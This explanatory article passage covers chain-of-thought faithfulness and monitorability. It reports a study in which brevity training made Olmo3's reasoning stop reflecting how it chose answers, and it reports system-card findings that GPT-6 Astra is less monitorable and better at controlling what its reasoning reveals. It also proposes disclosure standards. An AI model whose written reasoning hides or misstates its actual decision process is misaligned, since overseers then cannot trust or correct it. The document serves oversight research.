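Many developers want shorter reasoning because it costs less to generate. Rewarding brevity also puts pressure on the reasoning text, but on its length rather than its claims. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this pressure on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on 2,223 mathematics problems with three methods. One cut off responses at a fixed length, another gave the model a target length, and the third favoured attempts that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

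They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helped another model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

An increase from 0.70 to 0.80 gives a score of 0.33, because the reasoning removed a third of the errors.

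The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but one method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46).

In one diabetes task, Olmo3 at first based nearly all its answers on a patient's glucose level, and this was explicit in its reasoning. After training, its reasoning still presented a raised glucose level as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Agreement with its most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

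To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted influences such as a user's political views or a colleague's wrong diagnosis. The models mostly continued to acknowledge them, except after very heavy shortening. Anwar and colleagues found a decline, but their judge looked for every step needed to reach the answer, which takes more space than the single sentence in which a model can admit an influence.

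The same difference may apply to research agents. In a short thought, an agent can write that it already knew Halmby, but it can't explain how it weighed five conflicting sources. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not train agents to search, so this still needs a direct test.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. It also reports that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning and is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

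Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets it do more of its reasoning internally, but note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the design caused the decline, not grading the written reasoning can't fix it, because the model would still need to write down less of its reasoning. The decline therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI graded Astra's reasoning.

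Other developers report smaller or less certain changes. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic found that, under the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. The developers use different tests, so these reports can't show which model is easiest to monitor.

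### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report the same five kinds of information for each major model.

| Question | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| Does the model need written reasoning for complex tasks? | Access to the raw reasoning and relevant design details for qualified outsiders |
| Can people read it? | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| Does it reflect how the model reached its answer? | Results from several faithfulness tests, before and after post-training |
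| Does a monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Does the reasoning help the monitor? | Results with actions only, reasoning only, and the full record |

They chose these from 21 candidates by scoring each for usefulness and practicality, then consulting about ten researchers on the highest-scoring ones. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least one company had reported each of the five, but none had reported them all.

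Outside access matters most because other researchers need the raw reasoning to reproduce the remaining results. Developers have reasons to restrict access, since competitors could train on the reasoning and it may contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already received raw reasoning from developers under agreed terms.

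None of the five disclosures directly states whether graders saw the reasoning during training. A developer could settle this by listing which text each reward covers, as the table of four methods does here. Comparing faithfulness before and after training could reveal damage but wouldn't identify the cause.

The comparison between actions alone and the full record would be especially useful for research agents, because it could show whether search logs are enough to catch behaviour like that in SciConBench or overseers also need the agent's thoughts. Neither this comparison nor the other disclosures would test whether an agent relied on the pages it cites.

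Davies and Bearman expect a decline in monitorability to hurt a developer's reputation if it is disclosed. They acknowledge that this may not be enough, because OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway.
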